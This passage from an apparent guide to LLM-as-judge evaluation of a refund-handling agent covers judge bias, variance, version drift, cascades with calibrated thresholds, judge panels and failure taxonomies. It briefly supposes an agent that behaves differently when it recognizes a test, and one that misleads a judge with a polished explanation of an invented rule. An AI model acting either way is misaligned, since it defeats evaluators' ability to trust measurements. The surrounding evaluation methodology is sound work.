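Suppose the agent fails in a third of its conversations. The cheap judge from the earlier example, with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95%, would give a failure rate of 30%, which is 3.3 points too low. For $136, the developer could run 500 scenarios with this judge or 210 with the strong one. The variance per conversation is about 0.22 for both judges, because the variance of a pass-or-fail score depends only on the reported rate. At this budget, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) would be 3.9 points for the cheap judge and 3.2 for the strong judge, if the strong judge were unbiased. Running 5,000 conversations with the cheap judge would cost $1,360 and still leave an error of 3.4 points.

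The cheap judge would be the better choice if its bias were below about 2.5 points, or 1.6 points if the developer used caching to reduce the strong judge's cost. It is also more likely to be the better choice when the developer only wants to know whether a new version of the agent behaves differently from the old one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge for such comparisons needn't be more capable than the model it judges, because errors that are the same for both versions cancel out. This fails if the judge can't detect any of the change. It also fails if the agent recognizes the test and behaves differently during it, which a better judge wouldn't solve.

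Using several judges removes only the errors they don't share. In *CyclicJudge*, the judges take turns so that each scores an equal share of the rollouts, and their differences from the panel's average cancel. Errors shared by the whole panel remain, and they can be frequent. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the classifier Jev's most confident wrong verdicts. The three inexpensive language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on those cases, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

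### How often verdicts change

Judge models differ widely in how consistently they score the same transcript. Gupta and colleagues had several models score the same Bloom transcripts five times each, altering the prompts slightly to prevent caching. Claude models were very consistent, and Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially without extended reasoning and on transcripts with high average scores. This variation can change how many transcripts reach Bloom's threshold of 7, because the same transcript may get a 6 in one run and an 8 in the next.

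Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge chooses the better of two answers. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on 5.2% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. The true rates may be higher, because Ayyagari didn't prevent caching. Haiku's consistency is weak evidence that it is accurate. On Sunkavalli's English essays, it was the harshest of 11 judges. Its scores were 31% of the scale below those of two trained human raters, who differed from each other by about 1%.

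Most of the noise comes from close comparisons. Gemini's verdict changed at least once in ten runs on only 12.5% of the comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These changes largely cancel out in the total, and Gemini's top model, top three and top five were the same in every run. But with only 500 prompts, six of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the ranking would have been too small to distinguish from chance even if the judge had been perfectly consistent.

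An overall score can stay stable across runs even when many individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. This might not matter to a developer choosing between two agents, but an analyst reading the failed cases could get a noticeably different set each time.

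Verdicts on agent transcripts are similarly unstable, though the tests are small. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), verdicts differed across three runs for 6 of 100 transcripts with GPT-5-mini as the judge and for 4 with Gemini 3 Flash. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured the judge's variation separately from that of the full evaluation. Repeating the full evaluation gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points for two agents, and rejudging fixed transcripts gave 0.95 and 0.79. The judge may therefore add as much noise as the conversations do, but three runs give only a rough estimate, and at least one agent ran with different settings in the two tests.

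Ayyagari recommends at least five runs of any judge. The shop could get a first estimate of the judge variance by judging 100 stored transcripts four more times, which would cost about $1.90 with the cheap judge. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this variance is half the rate at which two runs on the same transcript differ.

### When the settings change

Repeating runs with the same prompt and model doesn't show how much the score depends on that prompt and model. In the simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), ratings from one prompt and model had a consistency of 0.93 across runs. A comparable coefficient was 0.74 when differences between prompts and models also counted as error.

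In the Bloom test of self-preference described earlier, changing the evaluator's reasoning effort changed the ranking of four Claude models (Kendall's W = 0.38) more than changing the examples or the conversation length did. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, but the other three changed places when the effort did. Gupta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.21 for the effort result, which means that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about a fifth of the time. Four models are too few to establish that effort generally matters more than length, but developers still have good reason to keep the effort setting the same between runs they intend to compare.

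Chen found that even the direction of an effect can depend on the tasks tested. The simulated customers wrote in either English or Chinese, and one agent sometimes "collapsed", meaning it gave at least five replies in a row of no more than two tokens each without calling a tool. On retail tasks, it collapsed in 6.5% of conversations with English-speaking customers and 13.2% with Chinese-speaking ones. On airline tasks, the rates were 9.7% and 4.3%. A developer who tested only one domain could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

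Translating only the agent's tool descriptions into Chinese was associated with a fall in the retail collapse rate from 9.8% to 0.65% and a 9.6-point rise in the success rate. The English results came from an earlier batch, so an unannounced change by the model provider could account for some of the difference.

### Why temperature 0 is no guarantee

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely one. Lowering the temperature often makes a judge's verdicts more consistent across runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

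Many current models reject the temperature setting. According to UK AISI, Anthropic's models always reject it, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject it when reasoning is on, which is the default for GPT-5.5 and later. Inspect then drops the setting with a warning and continues, so a developer who misses the warning may believe that the judge ran at temperature 0 when it didn't. Rao and Callison-Burch used temperature 0 for their other language-model judges but had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at 1.0.

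Models that accept the temperature setting can still give different results across runs. The judges in both Arena-Hard experiments ran at temperature 0 on a fixed version, and Chen got different conversations from identical requests. A likely cause is that providers process many customers' requests together. The mix can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. A tiny difference can decide between two almost equally likely tokens, after which the rest of the answer may differ. Some models also send each token through only part of the network, and other customers' requests can influence which part. Ayyagari names these mechanisms as probable causes but didn't test them.

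Even if temperature 0 made a judge fully deterministic, it could hide how doubtful a case is. A judge that would flag a transcript in 55% of samples at its normal temperature might flag it every time at 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. A lower temperature also doesn't correct a harsh judge. For the 11 judges that Sunkavalli tested at both 0 and 0.7, the average score differed by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

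### What a new version changes

Upgrading a model can change scores much more. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in every pair. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the Brazilian essays' scores by 133 points, while replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The smallest shift was 19 points. On the English essays, Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more lenient on average than 4.5, so a correction measured on one task may be wrong for another.

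An average also misses other kinds of change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open models scored machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mostly because of a shift in the overall level. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher, so no fixed adjustment could make their scores match. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading only those might not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

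Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems with about 200 judge calls before an upgrade. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge can barely separate good examples from flawed ones, the developer should not use it. If the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, the developer should rescore the old material or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, calibration may be enough. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, their check showed a shift in level of 0.45 standard deviations. The shift was 0.73 on a larger set of proposals, so a small check can detect a shift but underestimate its size.

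### Replacing a judge or simulator

To prepare for a model's replacement, the developer should record for every run the exact model version in each role, its reasoning effort, the prompts, the scoring criteria and the evaluation code, and keep the full transcripts with all tool calls and results. Inspect's logs include the model roles. Chen could correct the faulty τ-Bench scores only because the recorded tool calls could be replayed on a clean database.

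A dated model version is safer than a general name, because the provider can later point the general name to a different model. But providers withdraw old versions. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, and Ayyagari had to abandon a comparison with an older Gemini model. The developer should therefore compare the old and new models while both are available, and replace the model in one role at a time.

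To replace a judge, the developer runs both versions on the same stored transcripts. Suppose the old judge flags 125 of 1,000 conversations and the new one flags 155. Both flag 95 of the same conversations, the old judge alone flags 30, and the new one alone flags 60. The new judge raises the reported failure rate by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. That increase could account for the shop's entire rise between March and September. The developer should also run the old judge a second time. If its verdicts change on 50 transcripts, many of the 90 disagreements between the two versions may be noise. An expert can then read the disputed transcripts to find out which judge is more accurate.

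It is better to re-score the old transcripts with the new judge than to subtract 3 points from all later results, because the gap between the judges depends on how often the agent fails. If the old judge had a TPR of 80%, the new one had a TPR of 95%, and both had a TNR of 95%, their scores would differ by 1.5 points at a true failure rate of 10% and by 6 points at 40%. Re-scoring 12 monthly runs of 1,000 conversations would cost $57 with the cheap judge and $4,560 with the strong one at full price. It is also better to re-score old transcripts when the scoring criteria change, and Meridian Labs advises applying the new criteria to every side of a comparison.

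Replacing a simulator requires new conversations. The developer has to run the same version of the agent with both simulators on the same scenarios and have the same judge score the results. The runs should alternate between the simulators, so that any change the provider makes affects both.

Running 200 scenarios five times with each simulator would cost about $544, mostly for the target. With the variances used above, the margin of error for the difference between simulators would be about 3 points at best. That is small enough to detect a gap like the 15-point one between simulators in UserProxyBench, but not a change of one or two points.

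On a chart of results over time, the developer should end the old line where the model was replaced, start a new one, and show both results for the shared scenarios. If the judge changed, the developer can extend the new line backwards by rescoring the old transcripts, but if the simulator changed, this requires rerunning earlier versions of the agent.

A judge can also change without the developer's knowledge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes having the current judge regularly score a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Changes in the agent can't affect those examples, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified a judge change in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed,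 because each test is another chance for a false alarm. Li's method uses a test that stays valid however often the developer checks the scores.

The fixed set can be small if the shifts are large. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. A pass-or-fail judge would generally need more examples, because each verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000.

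A fixed set also can't show how the judge handles new kinds of conversation. In the recommendation system described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people therefore label a weekly sample of about 300 new outputs, weighted towards newer catalog items. If the judge has drifted too far from the human labels, the team revises the judge's scoring instructions and keeps the previous version in case the new one does worse.

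## Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A developer doesn't have to use the same judge for every conversation. Many refund conversations are easy to grade, such as one in which the agent refuses a late refund and the customer accepts. In a *cascade*, a cheap judge grades the easy cases and passes on the doubtful ones. For each transcript:

1. The cheap judge gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.
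2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the cascade keeps the verdict.
3. Otherwise, a stronger judge grades the transcript without seeing the first verdict.
4. If the stronger judge has its own threshold and doesn't reach it, the transcript goes to a person or stays ungraded.

If the cheap judge costs c₁ per transcript, the strong one costs c₂, and the cascade escalates a share e of the transcripts, then

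average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 20 and e = 0.25, the average cost is 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6, compared with 20 for the strong judge alone. The cascade is cheaper as long as e is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 95% here. In the earlier budget, the strong judge costs 80 times as much as the cheap one, so the total cost depends almost entirely on e. Escalating a quarter of the 1,000 refund conversations would cost about $100, compared with $380 for the strong judge alone.

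The formula assumes that escalated cases cost as much to judge as the others, but they may cost more. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used the classifier Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second to pick the better of two answers. The cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs but cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, because the harder pairs were more expensive to judge.

### Measuring confidence

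A cascade works only if the cheap judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The simplest measures of confidence are the probability the model assigns to its verdict and a number it states when asked. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested both measures on pairs of chatbot answers and found that they overestimated how often people would agree with the verdict. For GPT-4-turbo, the average gap between confidence and actual agreement was about 0.22 with either measure. For the small model Mistral-7B, it was 0.37 with probabilities and 0.41 with stated confidence.

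Their alternative, *simulated annotators*, imitates a group of human reviewers. The judge sees a few examples of one reviewer's past decisions and predicts that reviewer's verdict on the new case. It repeats this for N reviewers, and the confidence is the highest average probability:

confidence = maximum over verdicts y of (1/N) × Σⱼ pⱼ(y)

Here pⱼ(y) is the probability of verdict y when the judge imitates reviewer j. Suppose the shop has labels from five reviewers, and the judge's probabilities of a violation are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The verdict is "violation" with a confidence of 0.70, which is lower than most of the individual probabilities because one simulated reviewer disagrees.

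With five simulated annotators, GPT-4-turbo's gap fell from 0.217 to 0.095, and Mistral-7B's fell to 0.075. When Jung and colleagues put random labels on the examples, GPT-4-turbo's gap still fell to 0.113, so most of the improvement seems to come from showing the judge examples and averaging several calls rather than from imitating real people.

Li, Miao and colleagues measured the classifier Jev's confidence in each answer by the largest probability it returned. On the 3,744 test items where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4%. On the other 1,106 items, Jev was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75.0%, so Jev's confidence was a good indicator of which items the stronger judge would help with.

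Jev's confidence was less reliable when a wrong answer was well presented. On another benchmark, 1.5% of its confident verdicts were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate. A refund agent might similarly mislead a confident judge with a long, polished explanation of a rule it has invented. When Jev had to check long answers without any reference text, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

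### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the kept verdicts are right. Jung and colleagues therefore set the threshold with a *calibration set*, usually of 500 cases with human labels. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable chance that the method misses this target, δ. If the judge keeps n of the labeled cases at a given threshold and disagrees with people on d of them, the upper bound on its true disagreement rate is

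R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ d) ≥ δ

where Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent verdicts with error rate R. The search begins with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. It stops when the bound rises above α and uses the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the shop wants at least 90% agreement, so α = 0.10, and sets δ = 0.10. At a threshold of 0.95, the cheap judge keeps 200 labeled conversations and gets 12 wrong, or 6%. The upper bound is 8.8%, so this threshold passes. At 0.90, the judge keeps 300 and gets 25 wrong, or 8.3%, but the upper bound is 10.8%, which is above the 10% limit, so the shop stays at 0.95. The method then sets the stronger judge's threshold the same way, using only the cases that the cheap judge didn't keep. It divides δ between the judges so that the overall chance of missing the target stays the same.

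Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The cascade met its target of 85% agreement in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. When they used GPT-4-turbo alone and chose its threshold from the observed error rate, without the upper bound, it met the target in only 54.4%. The cascade gave a verdict in 63.2% of cases, and GPT-4-turbo supplied just 17.5% of those verdicts.

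But that version didn't save money. With five simulated annotators, each judge ran five times, so the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. With one simulated annotator, it cost 66% as much as GPT-4-turbo and still gave a verdict in 60.9% of cases. One simulated annotator is therefore the better starting point for a developer who mainly wants to cut costs.

### What the guarantee covers

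The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration cases,

P(verdict agrees with people | the cascade gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

This is an average over all the cascade's verdicts. Like overall accuracy, it can be high for a judge that passes every conversation and catches no failures. To limit missed failures, the shop could calibrate the "pass" verdicts separately and require that at most 1% of them be wrong. With δ = 0.10, it would need at least 230 labeled conversations that the judge passed, with no errors among them.

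The guarantee also doesn't cover the cases without a verdict. Suppose the cascade grades 600 conversations, of which 5% are failures, and leaves 400 ungraded, of which 20% are failures. The agent's failure rate is 11%, but the graded conversations alone would give 5%. The shop has to grade the other 400, or at least a random sample of them, some other way. A single reviewer may not settle them, because people find these cases harder too. In Jung and colleagues' data, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer when the cascade gave a verdict, compared with 82% when it didn't.

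The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are random draws from the same population. Suppose the cheap judge misjudges 4% of the ordinary refunds it keeps and 25% of the conversations it keeps about store credit. If store credit makes up 10% of the kept calibration cases, the overall error rate is 6.1%. A new version of the agent offers store credit much more often, raising its share of the kept cases to 40%. The error rate becomes 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 25% = 12.4%, above the 10% limit, although the judge and its threshold haven't changed.

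Jung and colleagues' cascade still met each target in more than 90% of splits when they calibrated it on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. But Li, Miao and colleagues found a threshold that worked on ordinary comparisons and not on harder ones. They chose it with 96 labeled pairs, two-thirds from RewardBench, which contains mostly ordinary comparisons, and one-third from the harder JudgeBench. The cascade was 0.8 points more accurate than its strong judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on new RewardBench pairs, but 4.8 points less accurate on new JudgeBench pairs. Before relying on an old threshold for a new agent, the shop should have a person label a random sample of the verdicts that the cascade keeps. Replacing the judge requires a new calibration.

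### Choosing among many answers

In Jung and colleagues' experiments, the judge compared two answers at a time. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to choosing the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. With more answers, a judge divides its probability among them, so even a correct choice may receive a low probability. Higher confidence then no longer reliably means closer agreement with people.

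The method first makes a shortlist of the judge's top k answers. To set k, it records where the judge ranked the answer that people preferred in each of n labeled examples, sorts these ranks from best to worst, and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 examples and α = 0.10, k is the 900th rank in the sorted list. If that rank is 3, the judge's top three answers will include the human favorite at least 90% of the time.

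The judge then chooses one answer from the shortlist. Its confidence is the margin between that answer's score and the runner-up's. The method sets a threshold for this margin much as before, with a permitted error rate of ε. The combined guarantee is agreement of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81% if both rates are 10%.

The table shows results for GPT-OSS-120B choosing among ten answers, with a target of 81%. The ranges cover four datasets. Coverage is the share of cases in which the judge gave a verdict, and agreement is the average on those cases.

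| Method | Coverage | Agreement | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give a verdict | 100% | 54–60% | 0% |
| Original one-stage method | 41–49% | 80–83% | 61–70% |
| One stage, with the margin as confidence | 50–58% | 83–86% | 72–79% |
| Localize-then-decide | 64–72% | 88–90% | 95–97% |

About 40% of the improvement in coverage comes from the new confidence measure, and the rest comes from the shortlist. The method also works in a cascade. On one dataset of summaries, a cascade of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B covered 81% of cases, compared with 70% for GPT-OSS-120B alone. The largest model made 29% of the cascade's decisions.

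The combined guarantee requires the extra assumption that the shortlist doesn't miss the human favorite more often when the margin is large. Li, Zhou and colleagues found support for this in their data but can't prove it in general. Their method also assumes that the calibration cases are representative. The method is of little use for a judge that only passes or fails refund conversations, because there are only two possible verdicts. It would be more useful for choosing the best of ten draft replies.

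### Why savings are more certain than accuracy gains

A cascade and its strong judge give the same verdict on every escalated case. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the cases that the cheap judge keeps:

accuracy of cascade − accuracy of strong judge = s × (A_cheap − A_strong)

Here s is the share of cases kept, and A_cheap and A_strong are the two judges' accuracies on those cases. Compared with using the strong judge alone, the cascade gains accuracy on kept cases that only the cheap judge gets right and loses accuracy on those that only the strong judge would get right. The strong judge's advantage on the escalated cases can't make the cascade more accurate than the strong judge alone.

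Rao and Callison-Burch used their recorded verdicts to calculate how such cascades would have performed. For the health chatbot replies, Jev would have decided 270 of the 406 cases and passed the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Among those 270, only Jev was right in 18 cases and only Gemini in 10. The cascade would therefore have got eight more cases right than Gemini alone, a gain of 2.0 percentage points that could easily be due to chance.

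Such gains are rare because the judges make many of the same mistakes. Three inexpensive language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on its most confident errors (242 of 252). The verdicts covered 84 errors, 12 from each of the seven sets with graded scales. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that independent errors would have produced a rate of 50.3%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and human label. For Perplexity's Decider, the observed rate was 86.5% and the estimate was 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors, so their errors were hardly more independent despite the higher price.

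Some of these may not be clear errors. Human raters disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 cases that had individual ratings. The judges may have shared a reasonable reading of the criterion that the average human rating didn't reflect. These cases still limit the cascade's measured accuracy, because the second judge would usually have agreed with the first.

With an inexpensive language model as the second judge, the largest gain of any Jev-first cascade over the best single judge was 2.7 points. That figure is optimistic because the threshold was chosen on the test data. But on seven of the nine sets, a cascade tuned to match the best language-model judge cost less than half as much as that judge. Its accuracy on held-out data ranged from 1.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher. On the learners' essays, Jev's confidence didn't predict its errors, and the cascade cost 99.8% as much as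 the language model alone.

A cheap first judge also saves little money if it is rarely sure or rarely right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade that escalated 92–100% of cases and whose first judge performed close to chance. When Li, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the first judge on JudgeBench, the cascade kept only 8% of that model's verdicts and cost 98% as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone.

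The results with Jev as the first judge were more favorable. On the 1,610 pairs, the cascade scored 93.4% and GPT-6 Astra 92.5%. The whole gain came from RewardBench, where the cascade was 1.3 points ahead. On JudgeBench it was 0.7 points behind. Errors in RewardBench's labels may account for part of the gain. A researcher reviewed 29 RewardBench pairs on which Jev and GPT-6 Astra disagreed, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, and agreed with GPT-6 Astra on 17 and with Jev on 5.

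The savings depend on how well the first judge suits the task. On RewardBench, where Jev and GPT-6 Astra were about equally accurate, the cascade cost 27% as much as GPT-6 Astra. In a later live test on 570 harder pairs, Jev alone scored 76.1%. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

Jev did well when the verdict was evident from the text and worse when reaching it took reasoning, as in mathematics or code. For the shop, checking whether the agent asked for confirmation is the first kind of task, and checking whether it counted the 30 days correctly is closer to the second. A cascade may therefore save more on some criteria than on others. Neither study tested this on agent transcripts.

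In the live test, Li, Miao and colleagues set each threshold with 100 labeled pairs from the same task. Their rule limits how much accuracy the cascade loses compared with the strong judge, instead of guaranteeing agreement with people. Each labeled case scores +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the strong judge is right, and 0 otherwise. If d̄ is the average score and s_d its standard deviation over n cases, the rule picks the cheapest threshold for which

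d̄ − 1.645 × s_d / √n ≥ −0.02

In one of the two tasks, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points on the 100 labeled pairs. The lower bound was −4.3 points, so the rule gave 0.95 instead, which lost none. In simulations on the earlier benchmarks, thresholds chosen from the average alone lost more than two points on the remaining pairs 40–50% of the time, regardless of the number of labels. With about 100 labels, using the lower bound reduced this to about 5%, and choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to under 1%.

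### Panels of cheap judges

Letting several cheap judges vote is another way to avoid paying for a strong one. At the earlier prices, three cheap judges would cost about $14 for 1,000 refund conversations, compared with $380 for one strong judge. If each cheap judge were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine would be right 98.0% of the time.

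In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. If the models had made independent errors at the same rates, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8%.

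To measure how much independent information a panel contains, Kohli calculated its number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and φ̄ = 0.391, the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four added only about 0.22.

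On two other sets of language tasks, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more accurate judges a larger vote didn't remove the panel's shortfall. The weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if its judges made independent errors, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

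Rao and Callison-Burch found the same limit with newer models. A panel of three inexpensive language models was never significantly more accurate than the best individual judge, and on the essays it was 12.8 points less accurate. The panel also made 82 of Jev's 84 most confident errors. Adding Jev as a fourth judge didn't help significantly either.

A panel can still help a developer who has no labels and so can't tell which judge is best. In Kohli's main test, a judge picked at random was right 67.5% of the time on average, 4.5 points less than the majority vote. Once the developer has enough labels to identify the best judge, using that judge alone costs less and may be more accurate.

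A cascade can also use the level of agreement within a panel as a measure of confidence. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Escalating every split vote would have sent many of the panel's errors to a stronger judge, but it would have meant escalating 68% of the items. It would also have missed 29 wrong answers on which all nine judges agreed.

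## Finding failure patterns with a stronger model

A cascade or a panel can improve the verdict on each conversation, but the shop's developers can't tell what to fix from a list of 120 failed refund conversations. The judge may have given "refunded an ineligible order" as the reason for half of them, whether the agent miscounted the 30 days or gave in to a second complaint. One cause can also produce opposite errors. An agent that confuses the day and the month in a delivery date will refund some late orders and refuse some recent ones. An analyst can notice the shared cause only by comparing conversations, and it may have to propose a category that isn't in the judge's criteria.

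Finding the cause of failures sometimes requires comparing them with successes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of three to seven language models that debate a question before answering it. Besides failed debates, they examined 500 that ended in the right answer, and 91.2% of those contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But in 60% of the failed debates, the group kept a wrong interpretation after a correction had appeared, compared with 8% of the successful ones. The labels for failed and successful debates came from different prompts, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. An analyst that read only failures might have blamed the reasoning errors. The shop could give its analyst 120 good conversations in a separate call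 for about $2.

The order in which errors occur can also suggest a cause. Groups that agreed too early later ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of debates, 2.79 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. Early agreement and a persistent wrong interpretation often occurred together, but neither was much more likely after the other had occurred. Pitre and colleagues note that even a consistent order doesn't prove that the earlier error caused the later one.

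### From transcripts to failure types

Systems that look for failure patterns generally go through some version of these steps:

1. Extract the evidence from each failed run.
2. Label each failure or describe it in a sentence.
3. Group similar labels or descriptions.
4. Name and define each group.
5. Apply the definitions to transcripts that played no part in writing them.

In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) took the first four steps to study how AI agents fail at bioinformatics. They sampled 150 subtasks and analyzed every attempt that scored below 0.7 out of 1. Claude Opus 5 wrote a short account of each attempt, then rewrote it without the details of the task. Otherwise, the next step might group failures by subject. At the shop, for example, it could put complaints about headphones in one group and complaints about kettles in another.

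An embedding model then converted each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering algorithm found dense groups and left isolated descriptions unassigned. For each group, Opus 5 read the descriptions nearest the center and wrote a name and definition, which Shaked and Nagisetty edited by hand.

The result was 12 failure types that nobody had listed in advance. In one, agents tested only candidate genes they had listed themselves, instead of the whole dataset. But the 12 types covered only 42% of the failed attempts, and most of the others failed in ways too rare to form a group. A developer reading a report on "the main failure patterns" should therefore ask what share of the failures it covers.

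Shaked and Nagisetty also had Opus 5 label the attempts from a fixed list of 13 failure types. They measured how consistent the labels were with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labelers agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Repeated passes by Opus 5 had a kappa of 0.76, but Shaked and Nagisetty didn't check its labels against human ones.

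They used a strong model for every call, including those that described each failure. Pitre and colleagues did the same kind of work with cheap models. GPT-5.4-nano condensed each of 3,211 failed debates into a card listing the errors in each round and the supporting evidence, then proposed three to eight short tags. It assigned the tags to six broad categories and could leave a tag unassigned if none fit. GPT-4.1-mini reviewed clusters of the unassigned tags to find missing categories, and the researchers removed redundant labels by hand. Building the taxonomy cost roughly $13 to $24, or less than one cent per debate.

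A labeler needs the option to leave a tag unassigned, because if it has to choose from a list, it will put a new kind of failure under an existing tag. The cards also mattered, because when Pitre and colleagues asked models to assign the finished labels directly from whole transcripts, the results were unreliable, especially for the narrow categories.

### 650 cheap calls and four expensive ones

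Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of pairing a cheap labeler with a stronger analyst, in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*. They built add-ons that help a coding agent write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates fluids and rock underground. They compared several versions of the agent and wanted to know which mistakes each one still made.

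An ordinary program did the first step. It compared each generated file with a correct one and ranked the parts that matched badly:

impact = (1 − similarity score) × (number of components in the correct part + 1)

A badly matched section with ten components therefore ranked above an equally bad one with two. The program also counted events in the transcript, such as tool calls, edits and files the agent had read more than once.

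DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cheaper model, received this evidence for one run at a time. If the worst section scored below 0.7, the model also received an excerpt from both versions of the file. It chose one of eight categories, such as a missing block, a wrong value or no failure. It also named the section, gave the root cause in one sentence, cited evidence from the transcript and suggested what would have helped.

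The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro received only totals and score differences, and wrote a summary from them. The totals showed how often each category and section occurred for each version of the agent, and how many points were lost to each section. The differences compared each task's score between a baseline and the best version. The whole analysis took about 650 calls to Flash and four to Pro, and cost $5 to $7, or about one cent per call.

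On one set of tasks, missing blocks were the main fault in 6 of 51 runs of the basic agent and in 3 of 51 runs with two of the add-ons. The count for wrong values hardly changed, from 12 to 11. Ho and colleagues conclude that the add-ons prevent omissions but don't supply the knowledge needed to choose correct values. However, the fall from six to three could easily be chance. Each run also had only one label, so a file with both a missing block and a wrong value counted towards only one fault.

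DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a much narrower job than an analyst could do. It saw no transcripts, so it couldn't correct a wrong label, and the fixed list of eight kinds of failure left it little chance to discover a new one. The 650 one-sentence root causes would have been better material for discovering new kinds. At 40 tokens each, they would total 26,000 tokens, which GPT-6.2 Astra could read for about 21 cents. A developer who copies this design should pass on the root causes as well as the counts.

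### Checking that others can apply the taxonomy

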